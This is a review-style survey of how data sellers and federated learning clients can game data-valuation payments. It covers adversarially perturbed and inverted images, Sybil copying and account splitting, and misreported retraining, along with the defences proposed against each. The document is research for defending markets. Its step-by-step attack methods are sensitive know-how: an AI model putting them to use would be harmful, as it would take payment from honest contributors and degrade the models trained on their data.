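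Typical examples, by contrast, tend to be undervalued. A model that predicts an example confidently has a small gradient on it, so the example looks uninfluential even if the model learned a great deal from it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this the low-loss penalty. A seller of clean, ordinary data may therefore be underpaid even when no one has altered their data.

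### The Outlier Attack

A seller who has never seen the training data can't tell directly which examples would be outliers in it, so Wang and colleagues use the first-round model as a guide. If that model gives a low probability to an image's correct label, the image is probably unlike the data that trained the model. The attacker changes a real image's pixels slightly to lower that probability. The result is an adversarial example, which researchers usually make to fool a finished model, but here the attacker sells it as training data.

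The attacker does not change the label. Relabelling a cat as a dog would also create an outlier, but wrong labels usually make a model worse, so the valuer would probably score the example as harmful. Wrong labels are also easier to detect.

Finding the right pixel changes takes many queries. For logistic regression on MNIST, the attacker moves each pixel slightly up and then down, queries the model both times, and uses the two losses to estimate the slope of the loss. The attacker then shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss. A digit has 784 pixels, so this takes 1,568 queries per image and about 157,000 for a batch of 100. For neural networks, Wang and colleagues used a more efficient method called Simba, which changes one pixel at a time by 0.1 and keeps each change that raises the loss. Both methods use the model's probabilities, so returning only labels would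 make the attack harder. Limiting queries would too, but Wang and colleagues did not test either restriction.

The text version makes much larger changes. NanoGPT processes Shakespeare in blocks of 64 characters, and the attacker replaces the 15 characters that matter most to the model's predictions, nearly a quarter of a block. A spelling checker would probably flag these edits, so the text result fits poorly with a threat model that allows only small changes.

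### What the theorem adds

The attacker raises the example's loss under the old model, but the valuer computes scores from a new model trained on the altered example. Retraining could undo the attack, because if the new model fit the altered example well, the gradient would shrink and the score would fall.

Wang and colleagues proved that, for influence functions, retraining changes little when the dataset is large. Suppose one of $n$ training examples becomes $z'$, and the fitted parameters move from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta'$ as a result. Then for any test point $v$, the influence score $\tau$ satisfies

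$$\tau(z', v;\,\hat\theta') = \tau(z', v;\,\hat\theta) + O(1/n)$$

The last term is an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ as the dataset grows. The same bound applies to unaltered examples, so rivals' scores change little. An altered example that would have ranked well above them under the old model should therefore still do so under the new one.

The proof relies on each example having only $1/n$ of the weight in the average loss. Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least $m$ in every direction, and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Swapping one example can then move the best-fitting parameters by at most $4L/(mn)$. The gradients and the Hessian vary smoothly with the parameters, so the score also changes by $O(1/n)$. If $k$ examples are new or altered, the error grows to $O(k/n)$.

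This guarantees only that a high score will stay high after retraining, not that an adversarial example will have a high score, which depends on the argument about gradients and on experiments. Neural networks also don't meet the bowl-shape condition. In the main image experiments, 1,000 of the 11,000 second-round examples were new, so $k/n$ was about 0.09, and an error of that order could change some rankings.

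### What the attacks earned

In those experiments the developer had 10,000 examples in the first round. The second round added 900 honest examples and 100 from the attacker, who supplied about 0.9% of the combined data. The table gives the attacker's share of the compensation with the 100 images unaltered and after each kind of change. Wang and colleagues scored the logistic regression with influence functions and the two neural networks with TRAK.

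| Model and data | Unaltered | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.0098 | 0.0477 | 0.0631 | 0.0097 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 0.0112 | 0.0467 | 0.0668 | 0.0117 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0095 | 0.0213 | 0.0176 | 0.0125 |

If the developer paid out $10,000 in total, the Outlier Attack would raise the seller's income from $98 to $631 on the logistic regression and from $95 to $176 on ResNet-18. The extra money would come from the other providers.

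The paper's "ratio" is the new share divided by the old one, so 185% on ResNet-18 means 1.85 times the old share, a rise of 85%. The largest ratio in the main experiments, 643.9% on the logistic regression, is a rise of 544%. The abstract by Wang and colleagues calls these ratios "compensation inflation", so they are easy to misread as rises.

A large ratio can also come from a tiny starting share. When the small neural network trained on 16,000 images, the Shadow Attack raised the attacker's share from 0.02% to 0.62%, a ratio of 3,100%. The attacker's 100 images were 0.63% of the data, so the attack only raised an unusually low share to a roughly proportional one.

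The random-noise column tests whether any disturbance of the same size would do as well. On MNIST it clearly would not, since noise left the shares almost unchanged. The ResNet-18 result is less clear, because noise alone raised the share from 0.0095 to 0.0125, more than a third of the Outlier Attack's gain. That rise may be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues describe the noise results as nearly identical to the original shares and do not report how much results vary between runs. If so, chance could also account for some of the attack's gain on ResNet-18.

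The attacks also worked in other tests, so a fluke is unlikely. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the attacker supplied 100 of 60,000 images. The Outlier Attack raised their share from 0.0009 to 0.0056, and the Shadow Attack raised it to 0.0181, about twenty times the original. On the Shakespeare text, altering 20 passages raised the share from 0.0035 to 0.0092. The attacker does not need to know the scoring method either. With a small network trained on another set of digits, the Outlier Attack multiplied the share by roughly 2 under Data Shapley, 2.4 under influence functions and 2.6 under TRAK.

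An attacker with full access to the model would gain only a little more. Exact gradients raised the final share from 0.0631 to 0.0649 on the logistic regression and from 0.0176 to 0.0222 on ResNet-18. Hiding the parameters is therefore a weak defence if outsiders can still query the model for probabilities.

Two ordinary changes to the developer's procedure did not stop the attacks. The first was data augmentation, which adds cropped or distorted copies of each image to the training set. It lowered the attacker's share under the Outlier Attack to 0.0287 on the logistic regression but raised it to 0.0481 on ResNet-18. The second was to pay only for test points that the model labels correctly. The Outlier Attack still raised the attacker's share from 0.0110 to 0.0227 on ResNet-18 and from 0.0050 to 0.0273 on the logistic regression.

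### Inverting images to raise memorization scores

Do and colleagues consider a market where memorization scores determine prices. The attacking seller doesn't know the exact scoring method and, in the strongest attack, knows nothing about other sellers' data. Do and colleagues therefore consider this seller a much weaker adversary than one who controls the valuation.

The attack replaces each image with its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the ordinary matrix inverse. A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, which linear algebra can break down into simple patterns of different strengths. The pseudoinverse turns each non-zero strength $s$ into $1/s$, so a pattern of strength 10 drops to 0.1 and one of strength 0.1 rises to 10. As a result, the visible shape fades and barely perceptible detail becomes prominent. The seller rescales the result to a usable range, treats each channel of a colour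 image separately, and keeps the original label. The abstract mentions black-box access to model outputs, but the published procedure takes only the image as input.

The idea of using inversion came from a theoretical argument about sensitivity. Inversion can turn a small change in the input into a very large change in the output, as when 1/0.02 is 50 but 1/0.01 is 100. Do and colleagues argue that a sufficiently accurate training algorithm has to memorize some examples produced by such sensitive operations. However, the formal proof constructs one particular algorithm and doesn't deal with images, so it doesn't prove that inversion must work, and the main evidence comes from the experiments.

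The memorization scores are estimates from training 100 models per run. For a VGG-11 network, the table gives the average score of unaltered images and how much inversion added to it. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Unaltered score | Gain with 10 inverted images | Gain with 100 | Gain with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
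| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gain per image falls as the seller inverts more images, probably because inverted images resemble one another, so a model trained on a thousand of them can label one it has not seen. A seller paid in proportion to the scores would still do better by inverting more, since on MNIST ten images gain about 6 points in total and a thousand gain about 200. Do and colleagues did not apply any payment rule, and their results can't be converted into compensation shares.

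Exact memorization scores take so much computation that a real market would probably use faster substitutes. Do and colleagues tested several, including one based on how slowly a model becomes confident about an image during training. With ten altered images on ResNet-18, inversion raised this score by 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the dataset. Swapping in images from an unrelated dataset, such as clothes in place of digits, raised it by 0.48 to 0.58. The same swap barely changed the memorization score, adding at most 0.08 in the VGG-11 tests, possibly because the networks never learned to label a shirt "3". An image that a model never learns looks difficult under the confidence-based score, but a high memorization score requires the model to label the image correctly after training on it.

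Small changes to the images barely affected the scores. DeepFool, which alters an image just enough to change a classifier's prediction, changed the three substitute scores by between −0.03 and 0.01 on ResNet-18 with ten altered images. Starting from images the model was already unsure about helped slightly, but far less than inversion did.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, because the Outlier Attack also uses small changes that push a model towards the wrong label. Much of the difference probably comes from the scores the two groups used. Influence scores depend on the size of the gradient, which rises as the model becomes less certain. A memorization score stays low as long as models trained without the image can still label it, and they probably can if it looks almost the same as before. DeepFool also stops just past the decision boundary, while the Outlier Attack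 keeps raising the loss. This explanation is untested, because neither group tried its small changes on the other's scores.

Altering data can be even easier under valuation methods that don't use a test set. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) examines methods that value data by its variety or by how much it narrows down a model's parameters. A seller can raise their data's value by making up more varied records. Some of these methods use only the inputs, so a seller of housing data could report false prices without lowering the data's value.

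### The objection that the images look wrong

An inverted photograph no longer looks like its subject, so a buyer who inspected it would presumably reject it. Do and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that appearance is a poor guide to usefulness, since researchers have produced training images that look meaningless to people but still help a model generalise. They also argue that inspecting large datasets by hand is impractical.

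The reply about usefulness is insufficient. If inverted images helped the model, their high scores would be deserved and the seller would not be cheating. The attack is manipulation only if the images are worth less than their scores indicate, and in that case a buyer loses nothing by throwing them out. The accuracy results do not show that the images help. With 1,000 inverted images in CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's test accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.8% without them. Do and colleagues rightly conclude that checking test accuracy would not expose the attack.

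The argument about scale is stronger, but a buyer doesn't have to inspect every image. The attack moves the altered images to the top of the ranking, where images earn the most and where an inspector would naturally start. When Do and colleagues inverted 100 CIFAR-10 images, they averaged the 99.3rd percentile on the confidence-based score. Most of them must therefore have been in the top 2%, which is about 1,000 images out of 50,000. One person could look through that many thumbnails in an afternoon. On the score based on the curvature of the loss, the average was only the 78th percentile, so inspection would take longer, but the seller would also gain less.

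The objection therefore holds against markets that inspect the data they buy, at least for photographs. It is weaker for data that people can't judge by eye, such as sensor readings or genetic measurements. Do and colleagues' text experiment doesn't cover such data, because they replaced each token with another chosen by arithmetic on its position in the vocabulary, which would generally produce gibberish that a reader could spot.

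### Filters that would test each attack

Simple automatic checks should make the inversion attack harder. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and a filter could check whether this is true of a submitted image. Similarly, a language model could flag text with an implausible sequence of words. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a filter that compares new data with a small set of examples that an inspector has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. Once a buyer had found a few inverted images, such a filter might find the rest, since the same operation produced them all. A seller could respond by varying the alterations more, and *SAGE* leaves evaluating such adaptive attacks to future work.

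A seller could also blend each inverted image with the original until it passed the filter. A useful experiment would measure how much of the extra score remains at each level of blending. The DeepFool results suggest that little would remain once the change became hard to see, but DeepFool makes a different kind of change.

Defending against the Outlier Attack requires a filter based on the model's behaviour. The simplest would run each submission through the first-round model and set aside those with the highest loss, since the attack works by raising loss. Developers already use related methods that limit the effect of high-loss examples during training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, warns that most training-time defences fail against poisoned examples that look statistically ordinary. The Outlier Attack's images look ordinary to people but should have unusually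 high loss. The Shadow Attack may be harder to catch this way because it raises the scores directly, and an image can score higher without an unusually high loss.

Another candidate is self-influence, which measures how far an example's gradient stands out from the others. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and ranked all 50,000 images by self-influence. A wrongly labelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one 97% of the time, and the top fifth contained 94.1% of the wrongly labelled images. They did not test adversarial examples, whose labels are correct.

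Even if the filter worked equally well on those, it would flag many examples from honest providers. In Li and colleagues' test, the top fifth held 10,000 images, about 4,700 of them mislabeled. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the top fifth would hold 2,200 images, at most 100 of them the attacker's. A developer who rejected all 2,200 would mostly punish honest providers, including those with rare and useful data.

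Attackers can also adapt to filters. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that adaptive poisoning attacks have repeatedly reduced the differences that filters look for without becoming less effective, and recommends looking for properties that an attacker can't suppress without weakening the attack. For the Outlier Attack, a large gradient is such a property because it earns the seller the extra money. A seller who stayed just below a filter's threshold would gain less. But honest outliers have large gradients too, so a threshold strict enough to make cheating unprofitable would also exclude many of them.

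A valuer could instead change the score so that outliers lose their advantage. Barshan and colleagues divide each example's influence by the size of the shift that the example causes in the model's parameters:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert}$$

This keeps the direction of the shift and removes its size. In their CIFAR-10 test, the number of different examples in the top-five lists rose from 4,869 to 26,430, and the average probability of their labels rose from 0.511 to 0.928. Hammoudeh and Lowd use a similar correction in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), rescaling every gradient to length 1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared influence functions with a score that uses only the angle between two gradients. Influence functions often picked outliers, while the angle-based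 score picked images that looked like the test image.

These corrections would probably weaken the Outlier Attack, although none of these studies tested them on it. They would also make payments less accurate, because large gradients do affect training. A rare medical image that taught the model something new would lose part of its score along with the adversarial examples. A Shadow attacker could also maximise the corrected score by changing the direction of the gradient.

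Do and colleagues' theory suggests another way to protect memorization scores. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model, which caps the score a seller can reach by altering an image. The same cap would apply to honest sellers of unusual data, whom a memorization-based market is supposed to reward.

A payment rule can also remove the incentive to alter data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) designs payments so that contributors do best, on average, by submitting their data unchanged. This guarantee covers any alteration that a contributor could work out from their own dataset. An Outlier attacker also has the previous round's model, so the guarantee would need to be extended to cover periodic retraining.

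## Data providers who copy data or use several identities

A seller can earn more without changing any examples by posing as several sellers. The seller needs no access to the model or skill in machine learning, only a platform that pays accounts without checking who controls them. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, which *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) defines as one user creating several pseudonymous identities and using their combined effect on a system. The seller can list copies of the data under each identity or divide the data among them.

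### What a copy earns

Ann and Ben, the two sellers with identical data, each have a Shapley value of 1/2. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, worked out what happens if one of two such sellers lists the same data again under another name. If Ann does this, there are three identical accounts. Whichever joins first adds the full value of 1, and the other two add nothing. Each account comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each has a value of 1/3. Ann collects 2/3 from her two accounts, while Ben's pay falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The model is no better and the buyer pays no more, so Ann's whole gain comes from Ben. With ten accounts, she would collect 10/11.

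*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that extra copies of a dataset never lower the copier's total Shapley value under two assumptions. The first is that the value of data is submodular, meaning that a dataset never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it. The second is that a copy adds nothing to a collection that already includes the original. As the number of copies grows, the copier's total rises towards the worth of a model trained on the copier's data alone.

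The reason is that the copier's accounts together earn whatever the data adds when the earliest of them joins. With more copies, the earliest tends to join sooner, when there is less competing data. In an example from Han and colleagues, a seller's data adds 3 to an empty collection, 2 on average when one of two other sellers is present, and 1 when both are. Without copies these cases are equally likely, so the Shapley value is 2. With one copy their probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the total is

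$$3\cdot\tfrac12 + 2\cdot\tfrac13 + 1\cdot\tfrac16 = \tfrac73$$

A second copy raises the total to 5/2, and the total can't exceed 3 however many copies are added. Sellers therefore gain most from the attack when their data overlaps heavily with other people's. A seller whose data adds the same amount regardless of what other data is present already earns the maximum.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) tested the attack on the task of recognising handwritten 0s, 2s and 8s. An honest party held images of 0 and 8, and another party held images of 2 and 8. The second party created up to four replicas of itself. Under Shapley values based on accuracy, the combined value of that party and its replicas rose with the number of replicas, and the honest party's value fell. In a separate test with ten parties, each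 holding 1,000 images of one digit, as many as 50 replicas of one party reduced overall accuracy only slightly, so a buyer who monitored accuracy would probably not notice the copying.

### Payments that resist copying

The Banzhaf value removes the incentive to copy under Han and colleagues' assumptions. An account earns only from subsets that contain none of its copies, and each copy halves the proportion of such subsets. With one copy, the seller has twice as many accounts earning half as much each, so the total stays the same. With $k$ copies, the total is $(k+1)/2^k$ times the original, which is 3/4 for two copies and approaches zero as $k$ grows. In their experiments on forest-cover records and two sets of photographs, copying increased the copier's share under the Shapley value in every setting, while the Banzhaf value was robust to copying.

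This protection can disappear if the platform has a fixed sum to divide. After Ann copies her data once, each of the three accounts has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Ann still has 1/2 in total, but Ben's value drops from 1/2 to 1/4, so the values add up to 3/4. If the platform scales them up to pay out the full sum, Ann receives 2/3 and Ben 1/3, as under the Shapley value.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but multiply it by a penalty factor that shrinks as the seller's data becomes more similar to everything else on sale. At one setting of the penalty, Ann earns $1/(2e)$, or about 18 cents of each dollar, if she is honest, but only $2/(3e^2)$, about 9 cents, if she adds a copy. However, the platform pays Ann and Ben only 37 cents of each dollar between them even when both are honest. Ohrimenko and colleagues criticise the penalty for reducing honest sellers' pay. Falconer, Kazempour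 and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, add that it leaves the market open to spiteful sellers, who accept a loss to hurt a rival. In this example, when Ann copies her data, she loses about half her income and Ben loses about three quarters of his.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that if sellers are anonymous, no payment rule can both distribute all the revenue and be robust to copying. For example, if three accounts offer identical data, the platform can't tell whether two or three people control them, so it has to pay each account the same amount. If it also pays out all the revenue, a seller who controls two of the accounts gets 2/3 of it, instead of the 1/2 they would get without copying.

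Ohrimenko and colleagues avoid the problem by making every account a buyer as well as a seller. Each party pays for the improvement that the shared model offers over a model trained on its own data. The market pools these payments and divides the pool in proportion to Shapley values, using a measure of value that includes the benefit to each member:

$$v(S) = G(S) + \sum_{j\in S}\bigl[G(S)-G(\{j\})\bigr]$$

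Here $G(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of the parties in $S$. In an idealised version of the digits experiment, each party alone can recognise two of the three digits, for an accuracy of 2/3, and together they reach 1. Each pays 1/3 and gets 1/3 back. If the second party adds one replica, three accounts pay 1/3 each and the pool grows to 1. The new formula gives half of this to the honest party and half to the copier's two accounts combined. The copier pays 2/3 and receives 1/2, losing 1/6. In the experiment, too, the honest party's value stayed equal to the combined value of the replicas.

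The proof that this market resists copying assumes that data is supermodular, meaning each dataset adds at least as much when more data is present. Han and colleagues assume the opposite. Ohrimenko and colleagues say the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the idealised example works without it. A bigger limitation, which Falconer and colleagues point out, is that every seller needs a prediction task of their own. A hospital might want the shared model, but a songwriter who licenses songs may have no use for a music generator.

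Other proposals change how the market measures value. Falconer and colleagues use causal inference to value incomplete sets of features (the columns of a table) in markets for regression models. *A Survey on Data Markets* describes a method by Xu and colleagues that scores a dataset by its "volume", a measure of how varied the records are. Copies do not add variety, although made-up records can.

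### Splitting without copies

A seller can gain just as much without copying any data. Burnat and Davidson give an example in which two providers' data is worth 1 together and nothing apart. Suppose a hospital needs a model that recognises three rare diseases, and a model that misses any of them is useless. Ann has images of two of the diseases and Ben has images of the third, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

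Ann now opens a second account and puts the images of one disease in each. The model needs the data from all three accounts, so whichever joins last gets credit for the full value of 1. Each account joins last in a third of the orders, so Ann's two accounts together get 2/3, although the hospital receives the same images as before. Splitting increases her credit because one of her accounts is likely to join last, whereas copying did so because one was likely to join first.

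If $n$ providers each hold something indispensable, a provider who splits into $k$ accounts raises their share from $1/n$ to $k/(n+k-1)$. With ten providers, a second account raises the share from 10% to about 18%. The Banzhaf value again gives no gain from a second account and a loss from a third, but rescaling the payments to a fixed total gives Ann 2/3 of that total here too.

Few datasets are this indispensable. However, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, show that splitting also pays for ordinary data, and call it a shell company attack. Let $d(s)$ be the average amount that one more example adds to the worth of a model trained on $s$ examples from the same source. If a platform treats each account as one participant, splitting a dataset raises its owner's expected total whenever

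$$d(s) - 2\,d(s+1) + d(s+2) > 0$$

This holds for a typical learning curve that rises steeply and then flattens out, where each extra example helps less than the last but the drop in benefit gets smaller each time.

Suppose one, two and three batches of similar photographs produce models worth 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and a model trained on no data is worth 0. Ann has two batches and Ben has one. Under one name, Ann adds 0.75 if she joins first and 0.375 if she joins second, an average of 0.5625. Under two names, each batch is worth a third of 0.875, so Ann gets about 0.583. The expression above equals 0.125 here, and her gain is one sixth of that, about 0.021. This is a rise of about 4%, compared with 33% in the disease example. The gain from splitting therefore depends heavily on how the datasets complement each other.

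### The impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson use their example to prove that no payment rule can satisfy two conditions at once, if it has to work for every case in which more data never lowers the value:

- **Shapley fairness over accounts.** Every submitted account receives exactly its Shapley value, calculated with the accounts as participants.
- **Unrestricted false-name-proofness.** No provider can increase their total payment by replacing one account with any finite number of accounts.

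The first condition requires that Ann be paid 1/2 when she uses one account and 2/3 when she uses two. The second condition forbids that increase, so the two contradict each other. This happens even if every collection of data is worth either 0 or 1, so the contradiction does not depend on an unusual performance measure.

A platform can avoid this problem by giving up the first condition. Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each example and pay a provider the sum over their examples, which doesn't change when the examples are regrouped. If each disease's images count as one example, Ann earns 2/3 whether she uses one account or two. In effect, the rule pays all providers as if they had already split their data as finely as possible. Lee and colleagues proved that it is the only rule that satisfies their group versions of the Shapley axioms and also makes a group's value independent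 of how other data is grouped. The rule doesn't stop copying, because a copy is a new example with its own value.

The theorem also assumes that accounts are free. In the two-provider example, splitting into $k$ accounts gains $(k-1)/(2(k+1))$ of the total value. If each additional account costs a fraction $c$ of that value, splitting is profitable only when $c < 1/(2(k+1))$, so a cost above 1/6 would make every split unprofitable. For a $10,000 payment, that is about $1,667 per extra account, far more than a new email address costs.

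### Paying clusters instead of accounts

Burnat and Davidson's proposed fix, the quotient semivalue, treats each cluster of matching examples as one participant. The valuer uses evidence such as file fingerprints, similarity scores or records of origin to link submitted examples that appear to be the same. Examples connected by a chain of links form a cluster. The valuer replaces each cluster with a standard version, such as a single copy of a duplicated image, and calculates Shapley or Banzhaf values for the clusters. It then divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

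Burnat and Davidson proved that a false-name attack gains nothing if it leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged and the attacker's accounts together receive the same share of each cluster as the original account did. Copies can leave the clusters and standard versions unchanged if the valuer recognises them as copies. If the attacker splits data between accounts without copying it, the valuer has to know that the accounts belong to the same provider.

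The test of the repair used a simulated market with eight providers, each holding 60 examples for a four-way classification task. The table shows the attacker's total payment divided by what they would have been paid for behaving honestly, averaged over 50 runs. The similarity defence links examples with a similarity score of at least 0.99.

| Attack | Shapley value per account | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by true ownership |
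|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Similarity between examples works as well as perfect knowledge of ownership against copying, but does not help against splitting data across identities. Records of each example's origin gave the same results, because they identify copies of an example but do not link different examples from the same owner.

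Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.85 raised the splitter's payment to 1.84 times the honest level, above the 1.60 with no defence. The looser test merged data from unrelated providers into the same clusters, and the rule divided each cluster's payment equally among accounts, so the attacker's extra accounts took extra shares. A suitable threshold also depends on the data. In small tests with near-copies, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 photographs. On news articles, 0.85 and 0.90 worked, but thresholds of 0.95 and above failed, leaving a gain of 1.78.

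Equal division also fails in the original copying example. Ann's and Ben's datasets are identical, so all three accounts fall into one cluster, and Ann still gets two of the three equal shares. The valuer could assign the data to whoever submitted it first, but if both sellers obtained it honestly, one of them would go unpaid. Dividing the payment by owner would be fairer, but the valuer would need to know that Ann controls two accounts. Recognising copies is therefore enough only when no honest seller holds the same data.

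### Why removing duplicates does not stop splitting

After Ann splits her disease images between two accounts, no image appears twice, so a duplicate filter has nothing to remove. The submissions would look the same if the accounts belonged to two honest specialists, so no test of the images can distinguish these cases. The platform needs evidence about the accounts, such as identity documents, shared licences or patterns of use that link them.

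Alternatively, the platform can make payments that don't depend on how data is divided between accounts. Burnat and Davidson suggest removing duplicates and then using Lee and colleagues' rule, which pays each provider the sum of the values of their clusters. Ann would then gain nothing by moving her images between accounts. The platform would still need a fair way to divide the value of clusters that several people contributed to. It would also have to decide what counts as one example, because otherwise Ann could cut a record into two parts that are useful only together.

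Computation is also an obstacle. Even with Lee and colleagues' fast approximation, the number of performance measurements grows slightly faster than the number of examples, and each measurement generally requires training a model. This is feasible for small models but not for a large language model with millions of training documents.

Top-k payment based on influence functions avoids that cost and already scores individual examples, so a provider gains nothing by dividing them among accounts. It remains vulnerable to copying because two identical examples have the same gradient and therefore the same influence score. A copy of a high-scoring example can take a second paid place unless the valuer removes it.

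## Participants who cheat in collaborative training

In federated learning, participants keep their data, train on it themselves and sometimes help compute the scores. A dishonest participant can therefore choose what to train on and what to report at every stage, whereas a data seller has no further role after handing over a dataset. The server can't inspect the data to detect the cheating.

### How federated learning works

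*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) cites the real example of MELLODY, a drug-discovery project in which the participants, or clients, were competing pharmaceutical companies.

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current global model to the clients, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the models they send back. The standard method, FedAvg, takes an average:

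$$w_t = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{k,t}$$

Here $w_{k,t}$ is the model that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total across all clients. The server receives the returned models but not the data used to train them, so a client could train on different data from what it promised, or skip the training and invent the parameters. The client also receives a new global model every round, so it can keep adjusting its attack.

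In some systems, clients compute their own scores, so a selfish client can report a higher score than it calculated. This can happen with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that protects each client's privacy by showing the server only the combined result. The server then can't compare models with and without one client. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that leave-one-out becomes a self-evaluation in this case, with each client calculating its score and reporting it to the server.

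*TRIP-Shapley* (2025) measured this kind of misreporting among 25 clients who train together without a central server. Dishonest clients either added 0.5 to their own score in every round or inflated one another's. Their combined score reached up to 8.13 times its honest level under an existing method called DICE, and up to 4.02 times under TRIP-Shapley without its protection against misreporting. The protection reduced the inflation.

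A server that computes the scores itself prevents this, but it still depends on what the clients send.

### Misreporting during retraining

A server that holds all the data can retrain models to compute Shapley values without help, but in federated learning it needs the clients to do the training. The server divides each client's data into blocks, such as a bank's customers in one occupation. It then chooses a subset of the blocks and asks the clients that hold them to train on only those blocks.

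In the data overvaluation attack of Zheng and colleagues, a client switches to different data when the server has models retrained for data valuation. The server has already finished the real model and will discard the retrained ones, so the client can sabotage them without harming the model it hopes to profit from.

Suppose Ann holds two blocks of data and Ben holds one. An honestly trained model is worth 0.3 with one block, 0.6 with two and 0.9 with all three, so Ann's Shapley value is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.3. Ann then cheats as follows.

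| Blocks the server asks for | Honest worth | What Ann does | Worth the server measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Ann's | 0.3 | Trains on both of her blocks | 0.6 |
| Both of Ann's | 0.6 | Trains honestly | 0.6 |
| Ben's | 0.3 | Takes no part | 0.3 |
| One of Ann's and Ben's | 0.6 | Spoils her data so that it adds nothing | 0.3 |

Ben's block still appears to add 0.3 when it joins first or last. When it joins second, after one of Ann's blocks, it appears to lower the model's value from 0.6 to 0.3, a contribution of −0.3. His average contribution falls to 0.1. The total is still 0.9, so Ann's value rises to 0.8. If the clients were sharing $900, Ann would take $200 of Ben's $300.

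Ann knows which results to raise and which to lower because her Shapley value is a weighted sum of the worths of all the subsets. For any subset $S$ smaller than the full dataset, the weight on its worth has the same sign as

$$\frac{b_i(S)}{|S|} - \frac{b_i}{b}$$

where $b_i(S)$ is the number of client $i$'s blocks in $S$, $|S|$ is the number of blocks in $S$, and $b_i/b$ is the client's share of all the blocks. A client gains by raising the result when it holds a larger share of the subset than of the whole dataset, and by lowering it when it holds a smaller share. Ann owns two thirds of all the blocks. She owns the whole of a subset that contains only one of her own blocks, so she raises that result, and half of a subset that pairs one of hers with Ben's, so she lowers that one.

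The attack takes little skill. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, attackers trained on their full dataset to raise a result or, to lower it, flipped the features of the data they were supposed to use. One of the federated methods tested, SplitFed, has clients upload a numerical representation of each training example, so the number of uploads would reveal that a client had used extra examples. The attacker avoided this by shuffling its whole dataset and using a random portion of the expected size, which usually produces a better model than a single narrow block.

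### What the attack earns

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on bank records, apartment rents, three image datasets and two text datasets. Each task had three clients with 9 to 11 blocks between them. One randomly chosen client cheated, and the researchers repeated each experiment 15 times. The table shows the average change across the seven tasks and three federated methods. Beta Shapley is another semivalue.

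| Valuation method | Attacker's value | Other clients' combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +77% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Banzhaf value | +51% | −71% |

These figures are symmetric percentage changes, which are usually calculated by dividing a change by the average of the old and new values. On this scale, Ann's rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is 29% rather than 33%, and Ben's fall from 0.3 to 0.1 is 100% rather than 67%. A positive value that rises by 77% on this scale becomes about 2.25 times as large. An earlier version of the paper gave a rise in Shapley value of up to 210%, which can't be on this scale because symmetric changes never exceed 200%.

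Leave-one-out gave the attacker the largest average gain, although the results ranged from 6.5% to 187%. In the example, the server scores one of Ann's blocks by comparing the full model with a model trained on her other block and Ben's. If Ann spoils the model that leaves out her block, each of her blocks appears to add 0.6 instead of 0.3. Ben's score stays the same because it depends on a model trained on both of Ann's blocks, and she has no way to improve that model.

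The false scores also damaged later models. When the server used Shapley values to pick the highest-scoring blocks for a new model, the attack reduced that model's performance by 5% on average. On one text task, performance fell by more than a third when the server chose every block with an above-average score.

Hiding the make-up of each subset helps only a little, because the server still has to tell clients which of their own blocks to use. From this, a client can estimate whether a higher or lower result is likely to benefit it. Hiding the subsets reduced the average gain in Shapley value from 77% to 52% but did not change the leave-one-out gain. Each leave-one-out retraining run omits only one block, so a client told that one of its own blocks is missing knows exactly which subset the server is using.

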